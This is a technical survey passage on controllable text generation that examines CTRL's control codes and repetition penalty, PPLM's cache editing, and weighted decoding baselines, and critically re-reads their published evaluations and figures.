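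Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the prompt "A knife" with two control codes. Under "Reviews", it wrote that the knife did its job well, gave a rating of 4.0, and described a husband who used the knives on everything from chicken to beef. Under "Horror", it described someone screaming and a spider with burning tears in its eyes digging into her foot. The prompt "My neighbor is" led to a request for personal advice under "Relationships" and to a dispute over a swimming pool under "Legal".

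These codes changed the text's topic, genre and layout together, but they did not guarantee coherence. In the "Relationships" example, the title calls the neighbour a jerk, but the post opens by describing the neighbours as really nice people.

Adding a second code constrains the output further. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. Codes from different sources can also work together. Keskar and colleagues combined "Diet" with the layout of the translation data, in which an English sentence precedes its German version. CTRL then wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing weight that followed on from one another, unlike those under the "Translation" code, whose training data consisted of shuffled single lines. The code "Politics" followed by a French opening produced a French post, although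 Keskar and colleagues had found no such posts in the training data.

Web addresses allow the most specific requests, because they often contain a publication, a date, a section and a few words about the subject. The address need not exist, so Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. For 2007, CTRL wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, for 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. Given an address ending in "star-spotted", it wrote an astronomy story for CNN's site and a sighting of the actor Winona Ryder for an entertainment site. Changing the section from style to politics in an invented CNN address for a George Clooney interview changed the article's subject from his acting career to his political views.

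The address makes certain words more likely, but it does not retrieve any information. The 2007 address was dated 20 September, after Gordon Brown had replaced Blair as prime minister.

### Near-greedy sampling with a repetition penalty

Keskar and colleagues also proposed a new decoding rule. Their example was the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne, so random sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer that the model itself considers less likely. Greedy decoding avoids this, but tends to repeat itself. Their solution was to decode greedily, or nearly so, while lowering the scores of tokens that the model has already generated:

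pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / (t · rᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / (t · rⱼ))

CTRL's sampling formula is the softmax with an added factor rᵢ, which equals θ if token i has already appeared in the output and 1 otherwise. Setting θ to 1 gives ordinary sampling. Keskar and colleagues found that θ ≈ 1.2 gave a good balance between accuracy and avoiding repetition.

Suppose the most likely next token has a logit of 12 but has already appeared, and the best new token has a logit of 10.5. The penalty reduces 12 to 10, so greedy decoding picks the new token. If the repeated token had a logit of 15, the penalty would reduce it only to 12.5, and the model would repeat it. The model can therefore still repeat tokens it strongly predicts, which is why Keskar and colleagues say the method needs a model with sufficiently reliable probabilities.

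The formula gives a token the same penalty whether it has appeared once or twenty times, and it penalizes "the" as well as rare words. Dividing a negative logit by 1.2 brings it closer to zero, which makes the repeated token more likely instead of less likely.

CTRL's repetition penalty changes the output separately from the control codes, so later comparisons that include it test both conditional training and a decoding aid. The penalty should improve measures such as Distinct-n. It resembles the weighted decoding that See and colleagues used against repetition, but it divides logits instead of adding to them.

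Salesforce's (2019) instructions for running CTRL set the temperature to 0 and the repetition penalty to 1.2. At temperature 0, the same control code and prompt give the same text every time. Researchers who want a hundred different continuations of one prompt therefore have to raise the temperature and test CTRL outside its recommended settings.

### Guessing where a text came from

Because CTRL is already a conditional model, Bayes' rule can turn it into a classifier:

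p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c)

To guess the source of a text, CTRL computes the text's probability under each source's control code, p(x|c), multiplies it by the source's prior probability, p(c), and ranks the sources by the result. Keskar and colleagues first set the prior to each source's share of the training data, but this favoured the largest sources too heavily, so they gave every source the same prior. The ranking then depends only on p(x|c), or equivalently on the text's perplexity under each code.

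In the instructions that accompanied the model, Keskar and colleagues gave the example "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent". Its perplexity was 21.2 under "Legal", 24.6 under "Finance" and 27.9 under "Saving", the code for a forum about frugal living. Perplexity is an average per token, so small differences compound over a sentence. If each of the eight words is one token, the sentence is (24.6/21.2)⁸, or about 3.3 times, as probable under "Legal" as under "Finance", and about 9 times as probable as under "Saving". Some texts score almost the same under two codes, such as a definition of anarchism that had a perplexity of 34.45 under "Wikipedia" and 34.48 under "News".

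The results are sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the three most likely sources were forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations came first and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* explains that the version with a full stop is a complete statement, while the other could be the start of a longer sentence.

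Salesforce also presented the method as a way to find which part of the training data had most influenced a generated text, but the calculation only shows which label makes the text most probable. It does not trace the effect of any training document on the model. Both the paper and the announcement note that it also does not measure whether the text is true.

### Evidence that the codes work

Keskar and colleagues support their claim of control entirely with sample texts. They report no human ratings, classifier scores or perplexities for CTRL's output, and they do not compare it with another model. The paper's numbers describe the model's size, its training, the sampling rule and the probabilities of a few answers. Ficler and Goldberg had measured how much a wrong label raised perplexity on unseen reviews. A similar test of CTRL would have been simple, since the source-guessing method already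 computes a text's perplexity under every code.

Other researchers later measured the effect of changing the code. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, gave CTRL the openings of Wikipedia sentences under the codes "Wikipedia", "Opinion" and "Thoughts", the last two from Reddit forums. A classifier judged whether each text showed positive or negative regard for the people it described. For prompts about African Americans, regard was positive in 21.8% of texts under "Wikipedia", 12.0% under "Opinion" and 10.5% under "Thoughts", and negative in 25.0%, 34.1% and 32.0% respectively. For prompts about arts and entertainment professions, counting words such as "he" and "woman" led *BOLD* to class 12.2% of texts as male or female under "Wikipedia", 8.4% under "Opinion" and 5.4% under "Thoughts".

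These differences show that the code changes the output even when the prompt stays the same, but they measure attribute relevance only indirectly, because the texts can differ without reading like Wikipedia articles or Reddit posts.

A prompt can also influence the output more than the code does. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared CTRL's "Links" and "Wikipedia" codes. Without a prompt, the "Wikipedia" code gave clearly less toxic text. They also gave the model the first halves of sentences from the web and generated 25 short continuations of each. At least one continuation was toxic for 50% of non-toxic prompts under "Links" and 44% under "Wikipedia". For toxic prompts, the figures were 85% and 82%.

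Both codes use the same parameters, which CTRL learned from all its sources. Gehman and colleagues described the model under the "Wikipedia" code as trained on Wikipedia alone, so the small difference surprised them. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens and came from web pages, so they gave the model considerable evidence that the text was not from Wikipedia. Strong signs of informality in the rest of the input similarly overrode the politeness labels of Sennrich and colleagues.

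### Positive sentiment as a product review

Because CTRL's codes name sources, an attribute can be hard to separate from the kind of text in which the model learned it. For example, CTRL has no general code for positive sentiment. The nearest equivalent is "Reviews Rating: 5.0", which prompts the model to write a favourable product review.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) tested this code and its one-star counterpart. They generated 100 continuations of each of five openings, including "The chicken" and "The horse". They compared CTRL with their own method, GDC, which further trains a small GPT-2 to satisfy a constraint while keeping it as close as possible to the original model. All methods first sampled from the ten most likely tokens at a temperature of 1.0, with no repetition penalty. When CTRL did badly, they ran it again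 at a temperature of 0.5 with a repetition penalty of 1.2.

| Method | Positive: sentiment score | Positive: perplexity | Negative: sentiment score | Negative: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, temperature 1.0, no penalty | 0.28 | 76.52 | 0.16 | 82.05 |
| CTRL, temperature 0.5, penalty 1.2 | 0.78 | 26.80 | 0.44 | 28.50 |
| GDC, temperature 1.0, no penalty | 0.56 | 13.53 | 0.51 | 13.59 |

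The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more of the requested sentiment. Changing the settings nearly tripled CTRL's scores and cut its perplexity by about two thirds. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the poor results to the higher temperature, but they changed the temperature and the penalty together, so the test cannot separate the two effects. Lowering the temperature normally makes text less varied, yet CTRL's Distinct-1 score rose from 0.82 to 0.90, probably because of the penalty.

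Khalifa and colleagues conclude that GDC controls sentiment better than CTRL, with lower perplexity. That holds when all methods use the same settings, but with the adjusted settings CTRL did much better than GDC on positive sentiment and somewhat worse on negative. The measurements also favoured GDC, because it was trained with the same sentiment classifier that scored the outputs, and the perplexities were computed with the small GPT-2 that GDC started from. Text close to what GPT-2 would generate has low perplexity under GPT-2, whether or not people would find it more fluent.

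Some of CTRL's samples read like product reviews, a problem that the sentiment scores don't measure. One positive continuation describes a chicken ordered from Amazon that has not yet arrived. A negative one reads "The chicken died on me after 8 months" and expresses doubt that "the unit" is compatible with young chickens. At the lower temperature, CTRL wrote mostly reviews. The settings that gave the best sentiment scores therefore also produced the most review-like text, and would have been of little use to someone who wanted a cheerful news report.

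*GeDi* (2020), a paper on a weighted-decoding method, tested the same limitation with human raters, who judged each text's sentiment, how much it read like a book, and whether it resembled an Amazon or film review. CTRL had difficulty controlling the tone of book-like text and tended to drift into Amazon reviews.

This limitation comes from the choice of labels, not from conditional training in general. In CTRL's data, star ratings appeared only with product reviews, so the model had little chance to learn what a high rating would mean in a novel. Ficler and Goldberg's model could write personal sentences about plot without having been trained on any, but its training data included each label in many other combinations.

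### Adding new codes

Dathathri and colleagues objected that CTRL's quality required fixing the codes in advance and training a very large model. Khalifa and colleagues report that CTRL produces very bad text when given codes it was not trained on, and the model's instructions suggest checking that the first token is valid if the output is nonsense. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, so repeating it for each new attribute would be impractical for most users.

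They can instead continue training the finished model on a smaller set of texts with new labels, which is called fine-tuning. Salesforce released code for this on 25 September 2019. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, fine-tuned CTRL to write one-sentence arguments. Each of their control codes combined a topic, a side and an aspect. For example, "Nuclear energy CON cancer" is the code for an argument against nuclear energy that mentions cancer.

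Schiller and colleagues collected documents on eight topics from Reddit and from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They used existing classifiers to pick out the arguments and label them for or against. To find the aspects, they trained another model on 5,032 arguments that crowdworkers had annotated. They then grouped arguments with the same topic, stance and aspect, and put the control code in front of each training sequence. Fine-tuning on 1.6 million sentences took about five days on a single graphics processor.

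The requested aspect, or a synonym, appeared in 79% of the arguments from the Reddit version and 74% of those from the Common Crawl version. A model fine-tuned without aspect labels included it in only 8% of its arguments when given the same codes. This is good evidence that the new labels worked, although an argument can contain the right word and still not make sense. For example, one output for "marijuana legalization PRO benefits" was a fragment about needing fewer police officers, followed by a stray number.

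Schiller and colleagues also checked the arguments with classifiers. About 14% of the Reddit version's outputs and 16% of the Common Crawl version's were not arguments. Most of the rest took the requested side, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.78 and 0.83. The same classification system had labelled the training data, so the model could have learned its systematic mistakes without lowering these scores. A separate quality model rated the generated arguments about as highly as human ones (0.71 and 0.76, against 0.75), but its ratings correlated at only 0.52 with people's judgements.

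The experiment answers much of the objection about the resources required. A research group with one graphics processor could add detailed codes. Because the data included arguments for and against every topic, the code for which side to argue was not tied to particular topics, as CTRL's rating codes are to product reviews. Someone still had to build the labelling system and find enough examples, and Schiller and colleagues dropped any combination of labels with fewer than 15 arguments.

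Gehman and colleagues had less success with new labels. They continued training a small GPT-2 on about 150,000 random web documents, each with a token marking it as toxic or non-toxic. Adding the non-toxic token to the prompt reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 44%. Continued training on a similar number of the least toxic documents, without labels, reduced it to 23%. A simple form of weighted decoding, which raised the logits of tokens typical of non-toxic text, reduced it to 39%.

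The difference between the two training methods may come from how the label was defined. Only about 2% of documents in that collection count as toxic by the usual threshold. If Gehman and colleagues used that threshold for their labels, nearly every document would have been labelled "non-toxic", and the label would have done little more than mark ordinary web text. The unlabelled method used a much stricter definition of non-toxic text, keeping only the cleanest 2% of documents.

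## Plug and Play Language Models make both methods baselines (December 2019)

CTRL could control only the attributes that its developers had labelled, and adding others meant further training. In December 2019, three months after CTRL's release, Dathathri and colleagues introduced the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which controls output without training the language model. PPLM uses a small attribute model to change GPT-2's activations during text generation.

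"Plug and Play Language Models" used CTRL and weighted decoding as baselines for its own method, PPLM. It gave all three the same opening words and had people compare the results. PPLM roughly matched CTRL and clearly beat weighted decoding. The win over weighted decoding is weaker evidence for editing activations than it looks, because PPLM's texts were also the best picked from a larger batch, and weighted decoding ran at a weak setting.

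### How PPLM edits the cache

A transformer uses earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens to set a weight for each one, then averages their values using those weights. These keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so programs store them in a cache instead of recomputing them.

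GPT-2 computes the next token's probabilities from the latest token and this cache, which Dathathri and colleagues call H. Earlier text can affect later text only through H, so they edit H and no other activations.

The attribute model determines the direction of the edit. It estimates log p(a|x), and the program then computes the gradient of that quantity with respect to the cache. The gradient has one number for each number in the cache, and it shows how quickly log p(a|x) would rise if that number increased slightly. Moving the cache a small distance along the gradient makes the attribute more likely. For each new token, PPLM works as follows:

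1. GPT-2 computes the probabilities of the next token, and the attribute model scores them.
2. The program works backwards through the network to find the gradient and makes a small change to the cache. It repeats this three times for topics and ten times for sentiment.
3. GPT-2 recomputes the probabilities from the edited cache, and the program samples a token.

The update rule is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

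where ΔH is the total change to the cache, starting from zero, g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its length. The step size α is the control strength. For sentiment, γ is 1, so each layer's step has length α even when the gradient is tiny.

For topics, the attribute model is a word list, and it treats the topic as likely when the next word is likely to be on the list:

log p(a|x) = log Σ p(w), summed over the listed words w

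For sentiment, PPLM uses a one-layer classifier with about 5,000 parameters, trained on sentences from film reviews. The classifier takes the average of the vectors that GPT-2 produces for the text's tokens. It must also account for the next token before the program has chosen one, so the program feeds GPT-2 the whole probability distribution instead of a single token.

PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by reversing the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues did this with a toxicity classifier on prompts that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output, and the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. They also tried three ordinary one-word prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, which produced much less toxicity to begin with. The share fell from 10% to 6% for one prompt and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. They did not run CTRL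 or weighted decoding on this task.

### Why an edit to the cache could reach unlisted words

If PPLM applied the gradient from a word list directly to the logits, the change to each word's logit would be proportional to

p(w) / S − p(w) for a listed word, and −p(w) for any other word

where S is the total probability of the listed words. Every unlisted word would lose ground, even one as relevant to science as "health".

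An edit to the cache that makes "research" more likely also changes the vectors from which GPT-2 computes every other word's probability, so words that tend to occur in similar contexts can become more likely too. Dathathri and colleagues give the example of a science text in which "question" and "philosophers" appear before "laws", the first word from the list. A single sample only illustrates the idea, since GPT-2 might have written those words without the edit.

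The formula also shows a weakness of word lists. Each listed word is pushed in proportion to its own probability, so the common words on a list get most of the push. ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022) describes a test with no prompt and the word list "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance". Most of the generated texts were about sport. Giving the rarer words extra weight produced more technical text.

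### Two terms that keep the text fluent

If PPLM followed only the attribute model, its output would soon break down. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an Uber post by members of the team, gives "great great great great great" as an example of the output when a program optimises only for positivity. This string scores well on p(a|x) but badly on p(x), the other factor in Bayes' rule.

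PPLM therefore uses the unedited GPT-2 in two ways. First, it penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Each update moves the cache in a direction that raises the attribute score while keeping the new next-token distribution close to the original.

The second, called fusion, takes a weighted geometric mean of the edited distribution p̃ and the original distribution p:

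p_final(w) ∝ p̃(w)^g · p(w)^(1−g)

Dathathri and colleagues set g to 0.9 for most topics and to 0.95 for sentiment. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.20 after the edit, but their original GPT-2 probabilities were 0.02 and 0.000001. With g = 0.9, fusion makes the first word about 2.7 times as likely as the second. The edit still has most of the influence, but fusion reduces the gain for words that were originally very unlikely.

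These two terms did not prevent all repetition. For topic control, the program edited the cache only for the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent text. It also discarded texts with low Distinct scores. In some examples, Dathathri and colleagues stopped editing after 20 tokens because GPT-2 otherwise kept repeating "experiment" or "science". Khalifa and colleagues cite these safeguards as evidence that it is hard to satisfy a control condition while staying close to the original model.

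GPT-2's continuations of "The potato" with the science list clearly show the effect of the step size. At 0.001, the text described the potato as a widely grown food and medicinal plant. At 0.01, the setting for the main topic experiments, it cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.02 it described a study of the gene behind the potato's taste. At 0.05, it had one sensible sentence before repeating "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition began after seven words.

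The right setting also depends on the prompt and the list. *PPLM Revisited* describes an attempt to reproduce the potato example with a list of military words. With the published code and settings, only one of three texts contained a military word. After tuning, all three did, but the military content had no real connection to potatoes. In a test of 400 combinations of settings, larger steps lowered perplexity but made the text more repetitive. Looping text also had low perplexity in the earlier experiments on decoding.

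In the same post, a plain prompt sometimes did better than PPLM. With a list of 50 machine-learning terms and no prompt, PPLM produced vaguely technical text, whereas the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset." produced text about machine learning without a list.

PPLM is also slow, because every token requires several forward and backward passes through the network. *Taming the Beast* reports 148.5 seconds per token for a large dialogue model. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) reduces this delay by using PPLM to write a few replies with the attribute, then training a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on those replies. The adapters produced more fluent replies than PPLM and expressed the attribute more consistently, with no gradient calculations during generation. But this method again requires training for each new attribute.

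*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) returned to cache editing with a method that takes less compute. It adds precomputed vectors to the cached keys and values just once, after the model has read the prompt.

### The reasons for choosing CTRL and weighted decoding

The two baselines test different claims about PPLM. CTRL, the strong baseline, shows how well a model trained specifically for control can perform. It had learned p(x|a) directly from labelled text and had more than four times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that PPLM steered.

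Weighted decoding used the same unchanged GPT-2 and the same kind of attribute model as PPLM, but acted only on the output probabilities. In principle, comparing the two would show whether editing the activations, as PPLM does, adds anything. Dathathri and colleagues called this baseline weak and cited See and colleagues' warning that weighted decoding often sacrifices fluency and coherence.

For topics, *Plug and Play Language Models* used seven word lists and 20 openings, including "In summary" and "The issue focused on". For sentiment, it used 15 openings, such as "The chicken" and "The year is 1910." PPLM and weighted decoding each generated three texts for every combination of opening and attribute. CTRL generated only one because its sampling was near-greedy.

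CTRL had a suitable control code for five of the seven topics, all but military and space. The researchers used "Technologies Text:" for computers and "Christianity Text:" for religion, while legal, politics and science had codes with the same names. For sentiment, they used the "Reviews" code with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0. Bryan McCann, one of CTRL's developers, helped with the baseline, so a serious mistake in running the model is less likely.

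Annotators judged relevance in blind comparisons between a text from PPLM and one from a baseline. Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. Annotators could answer "both", so the two percentages in a comparison can add up to more than 100. The topic comparisons used 100 pairs for CTRL and 420 for weighted decoding, and the sentiment comparisons used 30 and 90.

### Relevance, fluency and perplexity

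| Comparison | Relevance, baseline | Relevance, PPLM | Fluency, baseline | Fluency, PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, against CTRL | 50.0% | 56.0% | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Topic, against weighted decoding | 35.7% | 47.8% | 3.48 | 3.87 |
| Sentiment, against CTRL | 76.7% | 70.0% | 3.54 | 3.36 |
| Sentiment, against weighted decoding | 18.9% | 61.1% | 3.67 | 3.75 |

PPLM did slightly better than CTRL on topics and slightly worse on sentiment. It beat weighted decoding by 12 percentage points on topics and 42 on sentiment. In a separate test, annotators judged 11.1% of texts from the uncontrolled GPT-2 to be on topic and 19.3% to have the requested sentiment. Compared with those rates, weighted decoding had some effect on topic but apparently none on sentiment.

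The paper's discussion sometimes compares scores from different tests. For topics, it compares CTRL's 50.0% with PPLM's 51.7%, but PPLM got that score when annotators compared it with its own reduced versions. For sentiment, it gives CTRL's score as 80.0%, which is the figure for positive texts alone. The paired figures in the table above are the right ones to compare.

Dathathri and colleagues describe all three methods as similarly fluent. The ratings fit that description for CTRL, and for weighted decoding on sentiment. But on topics, annotators rated weighted decoding's fluency 0.39 points below PPLM's on the five-point scale, the largest gap of the four comparisons.

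Perplexity, which the team measured with the original GPT, gives a different ranking:

| Method | Perplexity, topic | Perplexity, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 39.85 | 42.1 |
| PPLM | 44.04 | 46.6 |
| CTRL | 24.48 | 37.4 |
| Weighted decoding | 32.05 | 31.7 |

The sampling rules probably explain much of the difference. CTRL nearly always took the most probable token, weighted decoding sampled from the top five, and PPLM and the uncontrolled model sampled from the top ten. Choosing among fewer tokens lowers perplexity whether or not the control method has any effect.

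The perplexity of 32.05 for weighted decoding also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which lists perplexities between 37.86 and 50.85 for individual topics, averaging about 42. For PPLM and the uncontrolled model, the appendix and the main results agree closely. The last revision, from March 2020, still contains both figures for weighted decoding. A perplexity of 32.05 would mean that weighted decoding made the text considerably more predictable than ordinary GPT-2 output, while 42 would mean that the text was slightly less predictable than GPT-2's and close to PPLM's. The perplexities therefore don't show how weighted decoding affected fluency on topics.

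### How close PPLM came to CTRL

The samples for CTRL were small. The gap was six texts out of 100 on topics and two out of 30 on sentiment. Either gap could easily be due to chance, so Uber's statement that PPLM "slightly outperforms CTRL" on topics is too strong. The results are consistent with a rough tie on both tasks.

The topic average also hides large differences:

| Topic | CTRL |
|---|---|
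| Religion | 100% |
| Politics | 50% |
| Science | 40% |
| Computers | 35% |
| Legal | 25% |

Annotators judged all 20 of CTRL's religious texts to be on topic. Without religion, CTRL's average falls from 50.0% to 37.5%. The paper does not break down PPLM's score in this comparison by topic, but in the test against reduced versions of itself, PPLM scored 54.2% on religion and averaged 59.0% on the other four topics. PPLM was probably well ahead of CTRL on most topics and far behind on religion.

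The near tie therefore depends on which topics were tested. If the researchers had included more topics like religion, CTRL would have won. They also left out military and space because CTRL could not attempt them. Excluding these topics made the quality comparison fair to CTRL, but it left out PPLM's main practical advantage, that a user can add a topic by writing a list of words.

A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews agreed with the requested sentiment in 96.6% of CTRL's texts and 78.8% of PPLM's, a much larger gap than in the human ratings. CTRL's sentiment codes tend to produce product reviews, so its texts probably resembled the classifier's training data. Annotators judged only how positive or negative a text was, so they did not penalize CTRL for continuing "The chicken" as a review.

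### Choosing the best of ten

PPLM generated a batch of ten texts and used its attribute model to rank them. For topics it kept the best three, and for sentiment it kept the best one from each of three batches. CTRL generated a single text for each opening, and the description of the weighted decoding baseline includes no ranking. Weighted decoding could have ranked its texts the same way, since it used the same kind of attribute model.

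Dathathri and colleagues measured how much ranking contributed by testing four versions of the system against each other:

| Version | Topic relevance | Topic fluency | Sentiment relevance | Sentiment fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Cache edits only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Cache edits and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

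On sentiment, ranking ordinary GPT-2 texts worked as well as editing the cache, and the ranked texts were far more fluent. Ranking helps when the model already writes suitable texts fairly often, because a batch is then likely to contain one. The two techniques worked best together, probably because editing put more suitable texts into each batch and ranking then removed the failures.

Cache edits alone lowered sentiment fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, the lowest rating in the study. Perplexity, an automatic measure, barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8, so it did not reflect the drop that readers noticed.

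On topics, cache edits helped much more than ranking. Dathathri and colleagues took this as evidence that shifting meaning inside the model works better than reweighting its output. But ranking finished texts is a poor substitute for reweighting each word, because it can only choose among texts that GPT-2 has already generated. The word list also seems to have ranked the texts poorly. If about 11% of GPT-2's texts were on topic, a batch of ten would contain about one, and a perfect ranking would put it in the top three. Roughly a third of the selected texts would then have been on topic, about twice the actual 15.8%.

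For the version with cache edits alone, the appendix again differs from the main results. Its scores for the seven topics average about 34%, not 46.9%, mainly because it lists only 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers. These two scores may be misprints, since ranking would otherwise have had to raise the computers score from 5.8% to 64.4%. The discrepancy affects the fairest comparison with weighted decoding, which scored 35.7% and also didn't use ranking. Cache edits were well ahead if the 46.9% average is correct, but had no advantage if the 34% average is.

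### Why weighted decoding was weak on topics

Ghazvininejad and colleagues had combined word features with beam search in their poetry generator, but beam search makes GPT-2 repeat itself. Dathathri and colleagues therefore replaced it with sampling from the five most likely tokens under

p̃(w) ∝ p(w) · (1 + τ) if w is on the list, and p(w) otherwise

With τ = 10, this multiplies the probability of each listed word by 11, which is the same as adding log 11 (about 2.4) to its logit. The poetry generator gave user-requested words a weight of 5, which multiplies their probability by about 148.

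Multiplying a word's probability by 11 often has no effect, because the sampler picks only from the five most likely words. Suppose the fifth most likely word has a probability of 0.03. A listed word then needs an original probability above 0.0027 to be picked. If "telescope" starts at 0.0005, the bonus raises it only to 0.0055, so the sampler never picks it. The poetry generator's weight would have raised it to 0.074, enough to enter the top five.

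This may explain why weighted decoding did well on some topics and badly on others. It scored 63.3% on legal text and 33.3% on military text, while PPLM scored 40.6% and 27.2% in a separate test of its own versions. On space, weighted decoding scored 10.0% and PPLM 45.0%. The military list has well over a hundred words, many of them common ones such as "company", "force" and "general", so at least one will often already be near the top of the model's ranking of next words. The space list has 18 words, including "asteroid", "starship" and "galactic", which rarely rank that high.

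Common words are also a problem because many of them do not indicate the topic. The religion list includes "balance", "choice", "community" and "control", which can appear in non-religious text. Weighted decoding scored 28.3% on religion.

A larger τ would have brought more topical words into the top five. It might also have produced nonsense like that See and colleagues found at high weights, so PPLM might still have done better. But all the reported results for weighted decoding use τ = 10, which gives only one point on its trade-off curve. PPLM's settings varied by task and even by topic, since religion had a different fusion weight from the other lists.

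### No strength setting for sentiment

For sentiment, weighted decoding multiplied each word's probability by the classifier's score:

p̃(w) ∝ p(w) · p(a | text so far, w)

This is Bayes' rule for a single token, with no exponent λ to increase the classifier's influence. It usually works less well early in a text, when the classifier's scores don't differ much between candidate words.

Suppose GPT-2 gives one word a probability of 0.40 and a more cheerful word a probability of 0.10, and their positivity scores are 0.55 and 0.60. The first word is 4 times as likely as the second. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.22 and 0.06, which only lowers the ratio to 3.67. Raising the scores to the power of 10 before multiplying would lower it to about 1.7, and a power of 16 would make the two words about equally likely.

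The design of the classifier makes this problem worse. It averages the vectors of all the tokens so far, so after 20 tokens a new one makes up only about a twentieth of the average. As the text gets longer, each new token changes the score less, until weighted decoding has almost no difference in scores to use when choosing the next token.

PPLM had the same weak signal but amplified it. It divides the gradient by the gradient's norm, so its steps for sentiment stay the same size even when the classifier's output barely changes, and it takes ten steps for every token. PPLM therefore exerted strong control while weighted decoding exerted very little, so the comparison varied the strength of control as well as where it was applied.

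The automatic results fit this explanation. The film-review classifier found the requested sentiment in 52.2% of the weighted decoding texts and 52.2% of the uncontrolled GPT-2 texts. Weighted decoding had lower perplexity, as expected when sampling from five tokens instead of ten.

### Did editing the activations help?

The experiment is good evidence that PPLM, as a complete system, controls text better than weighted decoding at the settings the researchers chose. The gap on sentiment is far too large to be due to chance. The experiment is also reasonable evidence that a 345-million-parameter model with a tiny attribute model can come close to CTRL in relevance, although PPLM needed ten attempts and much more computation per token.

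It is much less certain that the gain over weighted decoding came from acting on activations. The two systems also differed in ranking, in the number of candidate tokens and, for sentiment, in whether they could amplify the classifier's score. A cleaner test would have given both the same attribute model, sampling rule and ranking, and compared their relevance and fluency at several strengths. *Taming the Beast* reports that PPLM again beat weighted decoding, this time in dialogue, with a higher attribute score and lower perplexity. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on the particular prompts or word lists, but it still compares complete systems.

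The best argument for changing activations is that it can make related words more likely without anyone listing them. Dathathri and colleagues say that weighted decoding cannot do this, which is true of a fixed word list, except that one topical word indirectly affects the words after it. Other kinds of weighted decoding can do it directly. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues, in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, shift the output probabilities towards words similar in meaning to a chosen topic or keyword. A classifier can also score every candidate word. The sentiment baseline already worked that way, yet it did worse than the word-list baseline, so its failure cannot be explained by a restriction to listed words.

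Editing the activations also affects the text only by changing the next-token probabilities. At any step, weighted decoding would give the same distribution as PPLM if each word's score were the log of the ratio between its edited and original probabilities. The cache edit finds such scores by using what GPT-2 has learned about which words go together. A better attribute model might find equally good scores without changing the activations, and a word list multiplied by 11 did not seriously test that possibility.

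## Weighted decoding with trained guides (2020 to 2026)

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, introduced in 2020 and 2021, are weighted decoding methods that use trained models in place of word lists. The trained model, or guide, scores each candidate word in context, while the main language model stays unchanged. In their developers' tests, all three controlled text better than PPLM. GeDi and DExperts also beat CTRL, and FUDGE beat simple weighted decoding with a word list.

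Strong guidance still made the text less fluent. Fixes proposed between 2022 and 2025 reduced this problem without eliminating it. In 2026, a method called SWAI used word statistics again, with a large reported gain in controlling reading level, though the baselines were weak.

### GeDi: control codes as a classifier

Weighted decoding with an ordinary classifier is slow because the classifier has to process the text once for every candidate next token, and a typical vocabulary has more than 20,000 tokens. *GeDi* describes a guide that scores the whole vocabulary in two runs.

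The guide is a small language model trained with two opposite control codes, such as positive and negative. CTRL's developers had used Bayes' rule to guess which source a finished text came from. GeDi applies the same rule to an unfinished text and each token that could come next:

P(a | x₁…xₜ) = P(x₁…xₜ | a) / [P(x₁…xₜ | a) + P(x₁…xₜ | ā)]

Here a is the requested code, ā is the opposite one, and the formula assumes that both are equally common. For each new token, GeDi works as follows:

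1. The guide processes the text so far under each code, which gives two probabilities for every possible next token.
2. The formula turns each pair into the probability that the text will fit the requested code if that token comes next.
3. The program raises this probability to a power ω, the control strength, and multiplies it by the main model's probability for the token.
4. It discards the tokens with the lowest attribute scores, but keeps enough of the others to cover a set share of the total probability.

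In practice, GeDi also divides the guide's log-probabilities by the length of the text. Otherwise a long, clearly positive passage would push every candidate's score close to 1, and the guide would stop having any effect.

Comparing two codes cancels out much of what they have in common. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative code. The word's score then stays near one half, so GeDi does not push the text towards films.

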